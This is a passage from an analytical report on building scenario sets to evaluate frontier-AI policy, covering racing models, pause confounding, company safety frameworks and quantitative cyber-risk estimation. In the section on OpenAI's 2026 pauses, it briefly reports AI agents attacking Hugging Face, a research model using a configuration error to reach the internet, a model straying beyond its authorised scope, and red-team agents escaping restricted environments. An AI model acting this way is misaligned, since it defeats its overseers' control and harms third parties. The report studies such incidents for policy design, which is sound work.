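A fixed path is the easiest to explain, and it suits a scenario set that many specialised teams have to share. The last row of the loss table is a second fixed path, but someone had to think of the in-house response and write it in by hand, and would have to do so again for every new policy.

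A reaction rule makes the developer's response depend on a condition. For example, a developer might keep a model in-house whenever testing would take longer than the developer's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose testing takes three months, and a lead lasts six months if progress is slow and two if it is fast. The developer then complies under slow progress and shifts use in-house under fast progress, as in the table. The designer can also use the rule to test a policy that nobody had considered when she wrote it. If the government cut testing to six weeks, the developer would comply in both cases, though the shorter tests might catch fewer problems.

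Choosing the conditions requires some idea of what developers care about. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists reasons why AI companies might take too little care, including the race for market share, the benefit that rivals get from one company's safety research, and overconfident founders. Liability may also do little to deter companies from taking the largest risks. A company with $100 billion in assets cannot pay for more than a fifth of a $500 billion disaster, so it has less reason to prevent one. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which would benefit if people accepted that insurers could correct some of these problems, but the incentives he describes are plausible.

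A strategic model goes further and works out the response from the developers' goals. Two papers by the economist Li Gan show the difference this makes. They use much the same scenario, first with a company that obeys its regulator and then with companies that race.

### A company that obeys a risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly cap, such as 1 percent, on the existential risk that each frontier company may create. It also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading frontier halted. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both that monthly risk would stay under a ceiling and that no stage of AI development would arrive more than 12 months late.

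Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments and presents them as an illustration, not as estimates. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of irreversibly losing control of AI in that period is 75 percent. Outside assessors and a government cap would cut that chance to about 40 percent.

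The company divides its computing power among customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. Gan measures danger by a hazard rate, the chance per month of catastrophe if it has not happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′] e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model and F′ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having such a model at all, and the second is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each addition of ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard of every later model.

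Gan then calculates how much safety research the two promises require.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, even ignoring the danger of further progress. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower.
2. To close that gap, S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.
3. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
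4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.

The growth rate in the third step depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's 40 percent. If the true productivity is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) of that value, no policy can satisfy both promises.

Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the company also has to develop the model. In Gan's solution, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

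At 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss also leaves an 8 percent risk, but customers lose only 4.1 percent of that value.

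These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. Gan reports that the two bounds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, but that is because the ceiling falls along with the risk. If a regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492, a lower full-speed risk would make it easier to meet. The more useful finding is probably that the promises depend heavily on one unmeasured number.

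A "pause" also needs a careful definition, because its effect in the model depends on where the computing power goes and when the pause happens. Knowledge grows at 2.16 times the usual rate if the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, but at half the usual rate if it gives all its computing power to customers. Late in the 18 months, waiting adds more danger than it removes, because the existing AI model is already dangerous and little development is left for new knowledge to make safer. This happens from month 14.8 if customers get the computing power, and from month 16.7 if it goes to safety research. If safety research achieved nothing, one set of limits on how companies use their computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because each dangerous AI model would stay at the frontier for longer.

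A designer could use this model as a fixed path, because the company does whatever the regulator tells it. Gan represents the rival only through the 12-month deadline. If the rival also slowed down, the deadline could be longer, and if it sped up, the promise to stay ahead might fail even if the company met the deadline.

### Companies that race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early model in which the rivals do choose. It shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, with each developer making a single choice once and for all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same basic idea to the AI Futures Project's scenario. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research, and each tries to maximise

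e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that no company causes a catastrophe, which depends on H, the hazard accumulated across the industry. The second makes later arrival less valuable, where T is the arrival date and r is the monthly discount rate. The last is the company's gain, which is B if civilisation survives, plus a commercial prize Π that the company wins with probability p. This probability is higher if the company arrives before the others.

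A company that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two companies would lose as much as it would. It also improves its odds of winning the prize at their expense. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. The minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With Gan's numbers this is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points of accumulated hazard. If the companies chose a single speed together, they would accept the month for only 0.25 points, because the prize would go to one of them anyway.

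In Gan's model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, while under a shared rule they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. Gan also removes each of the two causes of racing separately, which gives a table that crosses them.

| Risk of catastrophe | Arriving early helps win the prize | Arriving early does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts a third of the danger it adds | 75% | 12% |
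| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 33% | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed lowers risk by 63 points in the first row but only 27 in the second. The contest for the prize therefore accounts for either 91 or 39 percent of the total reduction, depending on which cause the analyst removes first. The two causes interact, so Gan is right to report both orders.

The race model also shows that a fixed path misses how companies respond to changes in safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing companies respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Using the fixed path would therefore overstate the benefit by a third. Similarly, if a government made every company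 raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, companies would increase capability research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk would still fall, to 53.6 percent.

Gan's model is useful for comparing mechanisms, but it does not show that real AI companies are racing, because Gan chose κ to make the companies in the model race. The results also change a great deal with the inputs. If κ were half as large, the risk under racing would be 49 percent. With two companies instead of three, it would be 53 percent, and with four, 81 percent.

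Even the direction of rivals' response to a slowdown can depend on a guess about the value of the prize. When one of the three companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times B, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times B, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown, though they slow part of the way if one company slows a lot. A designer would have to estimate the prize before using this model to find out whether one company's small slowdown would spread to the others.

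#### When racing and restraint are both possible

The companies in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and react to each other. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, while companies can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Danger exists only while the leading company is above the threshold. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves.

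The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a summary measure of how high the hazard is. When it is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies cannot sustain a safe pace together, because either would gain by racing. When it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not stable, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Between these cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable.

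In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a company with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while first, so it races. It would slow down if it expected its rival to show restraint after catching up. The two payoffs differ by 1.5 percent, much less than any plausible error in estimating AI companies' profits.

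In the middle range, the same capabilities, profits and laws can lead to two quite different futures, so a scenario designer needs a scenario for each. The model does not show which is more likely. That depends on what the companies expect of one another, which the designer could ask experts about.

Fudenberg and Koh also use their model to derive a reaction rule in which both companies keep pace with safety, but if either departs from this, both race from then on. The threat of a race works only if each company can see what the other is doing. When companies learn about a rival's internal models only at release, a company that breaks the rule can build up a lead before its rival responds. At some hazard levels, restraint then lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

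If the testing rule led companies to keep models in-house for longer, it would also make it harder for them to trust one another to show restraint. A requirement to report internal capabilities might reduce both problems. The designer could add this requirement as a third option, provided that she also considers how companies might avoid reporting.

### When danger causes the pause

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If developers pause because a model is worrying, comparing models whose developers paused with models whose developers did not would mix the effect of pausing with differences in how worrying the models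 already were.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 30 percent of new models are dangerous. Without a pause, a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm, and any other model has a 2 percent chance. A pause for safety work halves both chances. Developers can partly tell which models are dangerous, so they pause for 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the others.

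| Type of model | Share of all models | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with a pause | 24% | 10% |
| Dangerous, no pause | 6% | 20% |
| Other, with a pause | 7% | 1% |
| Other, no pause | 63% | 2% |

Among models with a pause, the average chance of harm is (24 × 10 + 7 × 1) / 31 = 8.0 percent. Among the rest it is (6 × 20 + 63 × 2) / 69 = 3.6 percent. Pausing halves the risk of every model, but this comparison makes it seem to more than double the risk. If developers had to pause for every model, the average risk would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 percent, and if nobody paused it would be 7.4 percent.

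Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. Doctors give strong drugs mainly to very sick patients, so the patients who take them often do worse than those who don't. In symbols, the observed risk and the risk after an intervention weight the two types of model differently:

P(harm | pause) = Σ P(harm | pause, d) P(d | pause)

P(harm | do(pause)) = Σ P(harm | pause, d) P(d),

where d is the type of model and "do" means that someone imposes the pause. Of the models with a pause, 77 percent are dangerous, compared with 30 percent of all models.

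An analyst who knew which models were dangerous could compare equally dangerous models with and without a pause and see that pausing helps. But developers usually know more than she does. Suppose she has only a public test, which flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of others, while developers act on what they know about each model's actual danger. Pausing still looks harmful among both flagged and unflagged models. Among flagged models, the risk is 9.4 percent with a pause and 7.0 percent without. Among the others, it is 5.2 percent with a pause and 2.4 percent without.

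A hospital that learns the developer of its software has paused should use the observed figure of 8.0 percent, because the pause suggests a problem with the model. A regulator deciding whether to order a pause should use the figures for intervening.

She should also compare the order with developers' existing voluntary pauses. With those pauses, the average risk over all models is 4.9 percent, so an order to pause every model would remove only 1.2 points, not 3.7 points. If the regulator could identify the dangerous models, an order to pause only those would lower the risk to 4.4 percent while delaying fewer than a third of all models.

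#### Wording the question

Experts who supply figures for a scenario set can make the same mistake. A careful expert who learns that a developer has paused should conclude that the developer found something worrying. The designer therefore has to word questions about an imposed pause so that the expert has no reason to draw that conclusion.

| Question | What the answer would measure |
|---|---|
| If a frontier developer pauses training in January 2027, what is the chance of a billion-dollar AI-enabled attack that year? | The effect of the pause, mixed with whatever caused it |
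| Suppose that a court stops all frontier training for January 2027 because of a dispute unrelated to safety. What is the chance of such an attack that year? | The risk with an imposed pause |
| Suppose that the court rejects the case and training continues. What is the chance of such an attack that year? | The risk without it |

Each expert should answer both of the last two questions, and the designer should calculate the difference between each expert's two answers before combining the differences across experts. The instructions should state that the models, rivals and known incidents are the same on December 31 in both cases, but leave later events open, because the reactions of rivals and attackers are part of the pause's effect. They should also state what the company's researchers do during the pause, since Gan's two kinds of pause have very different effects on safety knowledge.

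As a check, the designer can ask whether the court order changes the expert's view of how dangerous the models were on December 31. If it does, the expert is still treating the pause as evidence. If an expert finds such a court case too contrived to think about, the designer could instead ask for the risk with and without a pause, for both a dangerous model and an ordinary one, and weight the answers herself.

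The pause in the question should still have a cause similar to what would trigger a pause under the policy. Researchers who stop because a model failed a test know what to fix, which they would not if they had stopped because of a legal dispute. If the regulator would order pauses only after failed tests, it is better to ask what would happen with and without the order once a model has failed a test.

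### What developers promise and what they do

Companies' safety frameworks are the obvious source of reaction rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for halting release but not development, so an analyst who assigned them the rule "stop training if the model is dangerous" would have been inventing it.

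All 12 frameworks also describe how their developers may update them. In February 2026, two months after METR's comparison, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An analyst who had copied the old rule into a model would have overestimated Anthropic's willingness to pause whenever the race was close. A model's rule for Anthropic now also needs its competitors' positions as an input.

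*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to another clause of this kind, which lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. With several such clauses in the industry, one careless company could lead others to lower their safeguards, so a model that treats each company separately might underestimate the risk.

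OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best recent evidence of what a developer does under pressure. Its stated rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk once a model in development reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
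| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models intended for release | Training and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and safety tests | Tests of the company's own defences |
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | 11 days |

In August OpenAI acted on signs that a model might be Critical without waiting for confirmation, which was more cautious than a literal reading of its rule would predict. However, the pause was narrower than the word suggests. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also stopped some internal use of its models for work that could run code or reach the internet, then let individual tasks resume after checking them. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

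Both pauses and OpenAI's cancellation of a release followed incidents, which matter much less in the frameworks than capability thresholds. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An analyst who used only capability thresholds as triggers would probably have missed both the September pause and the cancelled release.

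The September pause ended on October 1, after OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents had found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The pause therefore increased the number of known flaws, and a simple before-and-after count would make the pause look harmful.

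Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. So a reaction rule based on these events should end a pause when the company is satisfied with its repairs, without assuming that an independent reviewer agrees.

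The pauses at least seem to have set back OpenAI's research, which makes them better evidence than a promise. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to that research, and expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

But an analyst cannot calculate how often OpenAI pauses after an incident, because she doesn't know how many incidents there were. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI may pause after every serious incident if only two of these were serious, but it seldom does if dozens were. She can also learn little from these events about how other developers would behave, or whether they slowed down when OpenAI did.

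Responses to government action are rarer still. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company switched them off for every customer. An analyst who assumed exact compliance would have underestimated the disruption to American hospitals and businesses. One case cannot show that developers usually go further than an order requires, and they might do less than a rule requires if it is harder to enforce.

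With so little evidence, it is safer to use several reaction rules than to choose one. For OpenAI, one version might follow the published framework, another might add a pause of about two weeks after a serious incident, and a third might allow pauses only when the company has a clear lead. The designer should date each version and note whether it comes from a promise, an observed decision or a guess. If the testing rule does better than no rule under all three versions, the legislature can worry less about which is right. If it does better under only one, the designer should make developer behaviour a separate axis in the scenario set.

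### Exchanging response plans

Another way to get better reaction rules is to ask companies for more detailed ones. Mengesha argues that current safety policies focus on preventing harm within each company and pay little attention to how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, they would have important conversations for the first time, or act without knowing how the others were reasoning.

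Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in the plans, and it could restrict access to them while publishing the scenarios.

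These filings would give a scenario designer dated reaction rules from everyone involved, in a standard format. Comparing them would also reveal problems that can't be seen in any single plan. Suppose that two developers each promise to pause after a serious incident if the other pauses too. Both could keep their promises without either one pausing. After seeing both plans, the authority could propose a joint signal, such as a notice that commits both companies to stop on the same day. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this might help the companies settle on restraint when racing is also a stable outcome.

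Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. Mengesha acknowledges that ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that precise triggers reduce managers' freedom to decide. A company could also file an impressive plan that it does not intend to follow. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha also suggests requiring bonds that companies would forfeit if a trigger occurred and they failed to act.

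The registry is only a proposal, and the bonds would be hard to design. A bond smaller than the cost of pausing would not deter a company from breaking its promise, while a very large one might lead it to choose triggers that are almost impossible to meet. The authority would also need to know when a trigger had occurred, and for many triggers the company itself would hold the best evidence. A registry could still be useful before anyone had posted a bond. After each incident, the authority could compare what companies did with what they had filed. These comparisons would gradually build the record of promises and behaviour that analysts now have to piece together from news reports.

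## Producing the projections

Analysts of frontier AI have no standard model that they can rerun for each new scenario, the way an epidemic modeller can change the vaccination rate and run the model again. Many of the available numbers are capability scores, which don't measure harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that these scores are inputs to a risk model rather than its output. To turn a score into a number of attacks or a dollar loss, an analyst has to work out how the harm would happen and find a person or tool to estimate each part.

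### Breaking an attack into steps

The research group SaferAI has developed one way of doing this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the kinds of attack to model by combining types of attacker, target and method. In their cyber example this gave 560 combinations, which they cut to a few using past incidents and plausibility.
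2. Split each kind of attack into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose measures of AI capability, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times to get a distribution of yearly damage.

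For cyberattacks there are four factors, which the analyst multiplies together. An invented example shows the arithmetic.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group each year | 40 | 50 | × 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | × 1.2 |
| Damage each year | $10 million | $36 million | × 3.6 |

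The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, running malicious code and reaching the valuable data. If there are five steps and each works 70 percent of the time once the previous ones have worked, the attack succeeds 17 percent of the time. Raising each step to 80 percent raises the total to 33 percent. Modest help from AI at every step can therefore nearly double the risk, and an expert who modestly overestimates every step can nearly double the estimate.

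Splitting the attack into smaller parts makes each part easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, it may also lead experts to leave out some routes altogether, or to imagine one route when estimating a step and a different route for the next. In the second case, the product of their estimates does not describe any attack that could happen.

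The method compares levels of AI capability, so on its own it does not show the effects of policies. It also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities. A designer could model compulsory review or stronger safeguards by replacing that assumption with an estimate of the share of attackers who would still have access. This share should be applied only to the damage that AI adds. If a rule kept AI from half of the attackers in the example, yearly damage would be $10 million + 0.5 × $26 million = $23 million. Halving the whole $36 million would give $18 million, which is too low because criminals without AI would still attack as they did before.

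The method leaves out other links between the factors. Attacks that succeed more often would presumably attract more criminals, but the method estimates the success rate and the number of criminals separately. It also includes little about how defenders would respond, although a policy might work mainly by helping them.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Murray and colleagues get their estimates with a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert answers alone, the group discusses the answers, each expert revises alone, and the analyst combines the revised answers. For every factor, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies in that range. Experts choose this probability themselves because people asked for a fixed 90 percent range tend to make it too narrow.

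For the question about AI, experts estimate how likely a certain criminal group would be to write working malware with an AI model if a given task were the hardest that the model could solve. Solving a task means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The researchers encourage experts to think about what else such a model could probably do, since attacking a company is different from solving benchmark tasks.

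The analyst then fits a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the curve has the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the fitted curve. Suppose that a curve for the damage per attack runs from $100,000 to $600,000, with a best guess of $150,000. Its mean is about $217,000, because the high values pull it up. If all four factors were independent and had this much skew, multiplying the best guesses would give less than a quarter of the expected damage.

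Even estimating the baseline without AI takes a lot of judgement, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Experts therefore review the baseline figures. To test whether a reviewer was checking them, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He challenged all three. Other designers could copy this test with little effort, though it involved only one reviewer.

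### Ransomware against small companies

A companion report applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a panel of human experts for one of them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In this attack, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals its data and encrypts its files. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a workshop.

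The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they knew that colleagues disagreed. The correlation, calculated separately for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were no less sure of themselves when they were far from the group. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities.

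Fifty estimates per expert is too much work to repeat for nine kinds of attack, so the researchers also had a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

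The other eight models rely on the simulated experts alone. In seven of the nine, AI as capable as the best models of October 2025 increased the expected damage. It reduced the expected damage in the other two, which cover espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that clumsy AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the damage example above, a curve from $100,000 to $200,000 with the same best guess would have a mean of $150,000 instead of $217,000, so describing uncertainty differently would look like a fall of almost a third in the damage.

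The same mistake could easily spoil a comparison of policies. If one group estimates the present situation from old incident reports and another estimates the effect of a new law by judgement, part of the difference between their estimates will come from the different methods. The designer should use the same people and questions for every cell.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and see them as estimates for experts to criticise. This seems right, especially for the eight models without a human panel. The breakdown into factors may be more useful than the totals. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. If that held up with human experts, a policy that only limited how often each criminal could attack would reduce risk less than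 its supporters might hope.

### Stories for underwriters

A causal model can include only the kinds of attack that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* proposes a process for adding new ones. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision makers receive a summary. The teams then repeat the process, each learning from the other's work.

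Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Each company receives the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the districts under the plume, and uses them to estimate its likely losses. Because the scenario is so detailed, the estimates differ mainly because of what each company has insured and how it estimates damage, rather than because of different assumptions about the attack.

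The simplest model in the paper adds up the losses from a random number of events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the expected loss is the rate times the period times the average loss.

Suppose underwriters read a story in which AI-written malware spreads through a supplier of hospital software. They expect an event like this once in 20 years, with an average loss of $2 billion, and assume losses follow an exponential distribution, in which larger losses are steadily rarer. The numbers in this table are invented.

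| | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year | Chance of a loss above $1 billion within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0.05 | $2 billion | $100 million | 5.9% |
| Review prevents two in five attacks | 0.03 | $2 billion | $60 million | 3.6% |
| Backup systems halve the loss | 0.05 | $1 billion | $50 million | 3.6% |

The two policies reduce the chance of a billion-dollar loss equally, but backup systems prevent more damage. An underwriter who gave each case only a single "risk score" could not have shown this. But the exponential curve probably underestimates the worst cases. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling that tail separately.

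A detailed scenario, such as an attack on one street corner on one morning, has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. The underwriter therefore has to estimate the rate of a whole class of similar events, and the designer has to define what belongs to that class. The classes also must not overlap. If one scenario is about hospital software and another is about a supplier that serves hospitals, adding their losses counts some attacks twice.

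*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This is sensible because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable is not the best person to judge how likely it is. The paper also recommends stories with plenty of causal detail, including what might have reduced the harm. To compare policies, the writers would need to go further and write two versions of each story, identical up to the point where the policy matters. The underwriters could then identify where the policy stopped the attack, or explain why it did not.

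### Language models that rewrite the future

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for both the writing and the rating. It studies three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm there are three short stories set in the United States about five years ahead. In earlier work, members of the public had read these stories and suggested remedies, such as having schools teach digital literacy or news publishers disclose their use of AI.

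A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of remedies were in force. A model that the researchers have aligned with the public's ratings then scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude, meaning how many people the harm affects. The benefit of the remedies is

M = average over the stories of (0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in magnitude).

If severity falls from 4 to 3 and magnitude from 4 to 3.5, the benefit is 0.65 + 0.175 = 0.825. The overall score for a set of remedies is

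F = αM − βC + γD,

where C is the cost, D is how strongly the public supports the remedies, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses.

The 31 possible remedies for political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers search these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring ones, mixes them and tries small changes. It may miss the best combination, but it finds several good ones. It picks only a few cheap and popular remedies when the criteria are weighted equally, but many when reducing harm has a high weight.

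The speed is an advantage because no panel of people could rate so many combinations. But the model that rewrites a story also determines how well the remedy works in it. If the model was trained on many articles recommending digital literacy, it may write a future in which digital literacy succeeds. The researchers also define the rewritten story as one in which the policy has reduced the harm to some degree, so the stories are unlikely to show a policy failing or backfiring.

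A designer could test for this with a placebo. She would have the model rewrite the story under an irrelevant policy, such as a new design for road signs, and check whether the ratings still improve. She could also have it rewrite the story with no new policy, since rewriting alone might soften the ending. An improvement would count in favour of the remedy only if it were larger than the improvement from either of these rewrites.

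Making the ratings match people's more closely would not solve this problem, because the public doesn't know how well an untried policy would work either. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived reductions in harm, and they offer the method as a way to choose which policies to evaluate properly. The cost ratings are also fairly rough. They came from the research team, whose members agreed only moderately (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

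The ransomware study suggests that a language model is safest as a substitute for human experts when it estimates probabilities. The model's estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but diverged for open-ended quantities. The model also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model than from a less capable one, although the prompt stated that the more capable one could do everything the other could. A designer who uses simulated experts should therefore have human experts answer a sample of the same questions, including some about quantities, before relying on the remaining simulated answers.

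### Running every policy on the same draws

Whatever the source of the numbers, the designer wants to know the difference between two cells, and paired runs make it clearer. If the outcome has the same standard deviation s under both policies, and the correlation between them is r, the earlier formula for the variance of the difference becomes

2s²(1 − r).

With s = 10, sharing the draws raises r from 0 to 0.8 and cuts the standard deviation of the difference from 14.1 to 6.3. One fifth as many runs then give an equally precise estimate of the average difference.

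Extra runs are often cheap, and they can make up for separate draws when estimating a rule's average effect, but not when estimating the range of effects. Suppose that a rule prevents 15 attacks a year on average. With separate draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences runs from about 13 more attacks to 43 fewer, even after a million runs. With paired draws, it runs from about 3 fewer to 27 fewer. Separate draws make the range wider because they can compare a bad year without the rule to a good year with it, or a good year without it to a bad year with it. The second kind of comparison makes the rule look as if it might backfire.

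When a policy changes one of the factors in a causal model, the analyst can pair runs by drawing a percentile instead of a value. If the run without the policy uses the 70th percentile for the chance of success, the run with the policy uses the 70th percentile for the chance of success under that policy. Murray and colleagues already take the estimates for all the factors in a run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. To compare policies, the analyst would also use the same expert for both runs in a pair.

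Pairing can make things worse if r is negative, which happens when a condition that is bad under one policy is good under the other. Such a condition may well deserve its own axis, since it could change which policy is better.

#### When the model is a person

Asking each expert about every cell is a kind of paired run. Suppose three experts put the risk at 5, 20 and 35 percent without a rule, and at 3, 14 and 27 percent with it. They disagree widely about the risk, but their estimates of how much the rule reduces it range only from 2 to 8 percentage points. If a different expert had answered for each cell, the results could have shown anything from a 32-point fall to a 22-point rise.

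The pairing covers only what the expert keeps the same across the two cells, so the question still has to state the fixed assumptions, as in the example of the court-ordered pause. Her ranges for the two cells also don't show how sure she is of the difference between them. It is better to ask her directly for the lowest, highest and most likely number of points that the rule would remove.

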